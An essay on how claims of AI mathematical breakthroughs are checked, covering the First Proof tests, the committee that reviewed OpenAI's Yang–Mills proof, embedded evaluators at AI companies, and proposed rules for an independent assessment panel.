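The results were harder to interpret. The organisers' own trials produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct (Scientific American, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). OpenAI entered an unreleased model, and its chief scientist thought six of its ten proofs were probably right. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company withdrew one of the six and stood by the other five. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, later told Johnson that AI had solved six to eight, although nobody had formally graded the answers. The counts differed because they covered different systems and because some of those systems had human help.

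The rules barred people from contributing any mathematics. OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked fruitful, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI called this "limited human supervision" and admitted that a proper evaluation would have been cleaner. Whether this supervision broke the rules depends on what counts as mathematics. Telling a model which of eight strategies to retry is a three-bit hint, in Timothy Gowers's terms, and choosing well takes mathematical judgement. Anthropic (2026), a competitor with an interest in saying so, rightly commented that "the details of how the problems were solved matter a lot".

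Some of the proofs were also nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The organisers registered a non-profit foundation and decided to run the next test themselves.

### Ocelot, Badger and Marmot

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes from the first batch. Each contributor supplied a problem with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and promised not to work for an AI company between March and September. The contributors first tried their problems on several models, through a service that kept no data, and dropped two of the problems. One followed immediately from a known result. For the other, an AI search had found a paper that quickly gave the answer.

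The organisers then ran four systems on rented computers, with 24 hours for each and no human input. Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June to grade the 39 solutions, which were labelled with random animal names such as Ocelot. Two or three referees read each solution. It passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning ones the referees would trust a competent mathematician to make without checking them afterwards.

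Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best system, from a team at ETH Zurich and its partners, solved six, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). It was a harness, which is software that calls chatbots many times and has them check each other's work.

Before the test, each contributor had also written a public statement about how hard the problem was and what was new in the solution. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had adapted his problem from his own published theorem on paper Möbius bands, which had settled a question open for almost 50 years. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while somebody who didn't might need years. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved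 it, all by translating his published proof. Several solutions copied his wording and labels without citing him. Because of Schwartz's statement, readers already knew why it would be wrong to say that a machine had matched a feat that took mathematicians half a century, which a company could easily have claimed.

The statements also let readers compare how long people took to solve the problems with how well the AI systems did. Larry Guth of MIT spent three to four days on his problem, working on it about a third of the time over two weeks, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three mathematicians needed four to five weeks for a problem about an equation with random noise, and one system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees. Two problems can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be wary of ranking AI results by how long people took. Williams thought the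 unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature, not necessarily harder.

Nobody had decided beforehand what a total of seven would mean, and headline writers supplied their own standards. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) used a school grade, while the headline of Castelvecchi's article presented humans as the winners. But no person took the test. The humans in the comparison were specialists who had each solved a problem in their own field, with as much time as they needed, and probably no living mathematician could have solved all ten in a day.

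First Proof (2026) published its third batch of ten problems on 14 October, and every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich, solved nine for $1,888, or about $210 per correct answer. Its team now included Liam Price, the amateur solver of Erdős problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36, or about $5 per correct answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other three systems solved four, three and none. The organisers had introduced negative marks to discourage bluffing, and Anthropic's entry declined to answer five problems but still got two of the other five wrong.

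Referees now scored the credit given to earlier work separately from correctness. They found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. A single grade would have hidden this, which a mathematician deciding whether to use the model would want to know.

First Proof has weaknesses as a source of trusted interpretations. It has only ten problems, so a system that solves seven could have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The organisers also test only models that the public can use, but the unit distance and Navier–Stokes proofs came from models that nobody outside OpenAI could try.

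The third weakness is that the foundation and one of its editors have ties to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made unrestricted donations to the foundation. None of this money goes to its editors or directors, but the foundation puts company donations towards costs that include modest research funding for each referee. Blind grading makes it hard for referees to favour a donor's system, though it can't remove a general bias for or against AI. Two weeks before the third test, which included OpenAI's model, Nikhil Srivastava, one of the four editors, joined the group of nine mathematicians advising OpenAI. There is no sign that this affected anything, but the results page should list both of his roles.

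### A proof behind closed doors

When a company announces a result from a secret model, outsiders can't test the model on a problem whose answer they have kept hidden. They can only assess what the company hands over. OpenAI tried a new approach on 26 October 2026, when it announced its proof that Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to understand them.

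A committee of five physicists and mathematicians checked the Yang–Mills proof. David Gross, who shared a Nobel prize for work on the strong force, chaired it, and its members included Arthur Jaffe, who had helped write the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem. The committee chose to withhold the proof during the check. In a statement on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that they were making sure the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Other mathematicians objected to the secrecy. Two days later, the committee hoped to release the Lean code the following week, but not yet the accompanying 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The code came out on 10 November.

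The committee accepted the proof but made two criticisms, which it set out on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). First, the theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so a flawless proof of it could still have been about a slightly different theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. Second, OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

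Lean certification could not have produced either finding. Mathematicians had agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof, but they had no agreed formal statement for Yang–Mills, so specialists had to decide afterwards what it should be.

The committee argued that its experience showed the value of checking a proof before release. That experience shows that somebody had to check the proof, but not that it had to stay secret in the meantime. Outsiders might have spotted the weak theorem sooner if they could have read it. The committee's five members conceded that a group that delays releases should not also set the policy on delays. They said physicists should settle that policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and that they would stop delaying releases until then. They released everything they still held, marked each item as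 unassessed, and listed the problems they knew about.

OpenAI chose the people it approached, but the five still contradicted it on the wording of its theorem and on who deserved credit. This makes their acceptance of the proof more credible than if they had only praised the work.

### Comments by lunchtime

The Yang–Mills committee took a month, but journalists usually want an answer the same day. In Britain, many get one from the Science Media Centre, a London charity that opened in 2002 after bitter public arguments over genetically modified crops and the MMR vaccine. When a science story breaks, its staff collect comments from researchers and send them to reporters, often within hours. They do the same before publication for papers that journalists have received under embargo. The centre publishes the comments under the researchers' names, with their declared interests. It also limits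 how much of its income most donors can provide.

If five geneticists disagree, the centre gives a reporter all five opinions and names who holds each, instead of trying to reach a joint verdict. Its staff decide which experts to ask, so no company selects the quotations.

The short deadline limits what those comments can contain. Nobody could have read OpenAI's 250-page paper of August 2026 in a morning. People who already have strong opinions may also be more willing to answer at short notice, and a reporter who has six good quotations has little reason to look for a seventh expert. For AI milestones, a service like this would be safer if each expert said how much they had read: the whole proof, the abstract, or only the company's announcement.

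### Assessors with a desk inside

None of these outsiders can find out for themselves what a model did before it produced a proof. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies. Those evaluators assess safety rather than mathematics, but a panel would need similar access to find out how much of a proof the machine had done.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff at METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with four organisations, including METR. The four organisations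 work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A right to ask for a delay could matter a great deal for an AI milestone, even though an assessor can refuse, because most people form their impression in the first few days. A right to redact could matter more. For example, Tristan Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on his drafts, and a company could plausibly call its training records confidential.

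METR has shown that a reviewer can tell readers how redacted evidence affected its judgment without revealing the evidence. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about the risk from its models, METR reported that examples missing from the public version had given it a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence alone would have. The remaining weakness is that AI companies choose their own examiners, whereas banks don't choose theirs.

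### Rules for a panel

A panel should give each of the five questions to different people. The Yang–Mills committee could judge the theorem and the credit, but could not establish how many attempts the model had made. Epoch AI divided the work well by having Bloom choose 68 hard Erdős problems and doing the counting itself. Outside its official test, it gave GPT-6 Astra many more attempts and larger budgets. The model solved five of the 68 at least once, for over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Bloom could not have calculated that cost from his knowledge of Erdős, but Epoch AI's staff needed an expert like him to identify which problems were worth solving.

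Somebody other than the company should choose the panel. A mathematical society could keep a list of willing specialists and draw names from it for each result. The company could object to a specialist for a stated reason, which the panel would publish, but could not propose a replacement. The best judge of a particular proof may not be drawn, but the panel could call that person as a witness, much as First Proof asks contributors about their own problems but leaves the grading to referees.

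Panel members should publish their interests, including unpaid roles and any job talks with AI companies, and update them for at least a year. They should also publish their disagreements, because a joint text tends to include only what everyone can accept. The nine signed reflections on the unit distance proof were more informative than one agreed paragraph would have been. If a company removes material, the panel should say so and, like METR, say whether that material would have made the conclusion more or less favourable.

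The panel should write down what a result would show before anyone has it. Schwartz did this for one problem, and a panel could do it for a whole list. For example, it could state that a proof of a certain conjecture without human hints would show that a model can invent a definition, while a counterexample would show only that it can search. The panel should also say what a total score would mean and which people the machine could fairly be compared with. Some of these statements will turn out to be foolish, which is also useful to learn and can't be learned from a standard invented afterwards.

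Finally, members who say what a result implies should attach probabilities to events that people can check, and the panel should keep a record of everyone's forecasting scores. The panel should start early because it will need years of scores to distinguish careful forecasters from lucky ones.

### One page on the unit distance proof

Under these rules, a panel could have published the following page in the last week of May 2026. The panel, its confidence figures and its forecasts are invented, but the evidence is real.

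| Item | Who answers | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Two algebraic number theorists | Yes (99% confident). Daniel Litt checked the number theory, and nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof. |
| Is it new? | A geometer and a number theorist | The theorem is new, and so is the use of these number systems on this problem. The systems themselves come from older work. The model's paper failed to credit closely related research. |
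| How much did the machine do? | An assessor with access to OpenAI's records | Unconfirmed. OpenAI chose the problem. By its account the model produced the mathematics in one go and people improved the writing. Outsiders have seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning. |
| How hard was it? | People who had tried it | Hard, and famous: Bloom put it in his top ten in April. Eighty years exaggerates the difficulty, because most people probably tried to prove the conjecture and not to refute it. |
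| What does it imply? | A professional evaluator and a mathematician | At least one unreleased model can settle a well-known research problem. The panel does not know how many similar problems it failed to solve, and has no evidence about biology or medicine. |
| Dissent | All members | Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a suitable team could have found a counterexample a month earlier. Jacob Tsimerman, who once looked for one, found the successful approach too daunting to pursue. |
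| Interests | All members | OpenAI approached the first readers. The nine mathematicians' acknowledgements list no AI company. |
| Forecast | Three members | Lean will accept an AI-generated proof of a Millennium Prize problem before 2027: 5%, 10% and 30%. |

Policymakers instead had a memo, *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), published on 22 May by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The memo said that prominent mathematicians had verified the proof and that "the verifying mathematicians" considered it a novel breakthrough. As an example, it quoted the remark about recommending the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Gowers made that remark, and a reader would have assumed he was one of the mathematicians who verified the proof, but he was not. The panel's page would have prevented this mistake by listing who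 answered which question.

The panel would have had to revise its page within months. In July it would have added that Tsimerman was joining OpenAI. By September it could have cited a Lean version of the proof and raised its confidence a little further. By November the event it had forecast had happened, and the three members would have received Brier scores of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.49, all worse than the 0.25 they would have received for a forecast of 50%. One bad forecast wouldn't disqualify them, but the panel's next page should show it beside their names.

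The row on the machine's contribution would probably still be marked "unconfirmed". This is the least satisfying answer on the page and the one a company is most likely to leave out of its announcement.

### Slow committees without faces

A correction published a month after a headline reaches few of the headline's readers. The Yang–Mills committee took a month, but much of a panel's delay comes from finding and assembling people, not from reading. First Proof's organisers had booked thirty specialists in advance, so they could publish the referees' verdicts on 10 June, six days after the referees met. A standing panel could do the same for large announcements and publish its page in stages. On the first day, the page might mark most of the questions "not yet checked", which a journalist could report.

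Early access would help, but a company that can decide when the panel may speak also controls the news. Douglas and colleagues suggest holding material for a short, fixed period. The period should be the same for every company and begin when the panel receives the proof, so that nobody can extend it after an unwelcome finding.

People probably also trust a well-known person more than a committee, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI results. Far more people know who Terence Tao is than could name an editor of First Proof. But a panel could let a named member explain its findings on the radio, using stories like Lupas's ten-year struggle with one protein, which is easier to remember than a median score of 92.4. The panel should ask that person to separate its findings from their own opinions, since Moult's remark about a solved problem went much further than his contest's scores.

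Named referees are more accountable, but anonymous ones can criticise a powerful company without fearing for their careers. Buckmaster's account of his calls with OpenAI makes that fear seem reasonable. A panel could name the editors who are responsible for its verdicts and publish the referees' interests but not their names.

### Scarce specialists and tireless machines

Few people can judge a given proof, and those who can are busy with other work. When OpenAI sent a result on quantum information to Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version in 2016, he was too busy to look at it before the news came out. He then felt he should comment anyway, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* he presumed that the proof was correct because he had heard of a Lean version. He was candid about this, but a reporter in a hurry could still have quoted him as an expert who accepted the proof.

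Conferences have the same shortage. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years and expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, as AI makes papers easier to produce. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the 99 committee members would go from reading about 8 papers to as many as 16. The new rules, described in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, limit authors to five submissions each and require a video, because the organisers want authors to understand their own results.

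First Proof gives an idea of how much time careful refereeing takes. Thirty people met for two days and graded 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of one specialist's time per solution. At that rate, OpenAI's 372 groups of results from October would take one specialist about 570 days, or thirty specialists 19 days. The real figure would be higher because many of those papers are longer than the twelve pages First Proof allows, and the thirty would need to cover the right fields. The work would still be a small expense for companies of this size, which could pay into a common fund that someone else manages. A panel also needs to assess only the results that people are using to argue about what AI can do.

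AI models may take over the checking. GPT-6 Astra has found errors in physicists' answers that the physicists had missed, and a panel that refused to use such a model would give up its most thorough check. But models can also misjudge the work they check. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI proofs with those of Thomas Heath, Euclid's translator, and flagged 29 errors. Two experts confirmed 26 of them and overturned three. In those three cases, the judge had marked the AI proofs as incomplete because they left out a result about cubes that Heath had proved but the proposition didn't ask for.

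A judge that is right nine times out of ten about the errors it flags is very useful, but that figure doesn't show how many errors it missed. Readers need to know this to decide how far to trust a "correct" verdict. A panel could measure it by planting mistakes in sound proofs, mixing them with unaltered ones, and publishing how many mistakes each model caught and how often it raised a false alarm. The same test would work on human referees. The panel could also require that the checking model come from a different company than the one that made the claim.

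Better models will probably soon also outdo most people at finding borrowed ideas, and perhaps at judging how hard a problem was. A panel would then have less mathematics to do, but it would still have to decide which model to ask, make sure the company had handed over its failed attempts, and have its members sign the answer.
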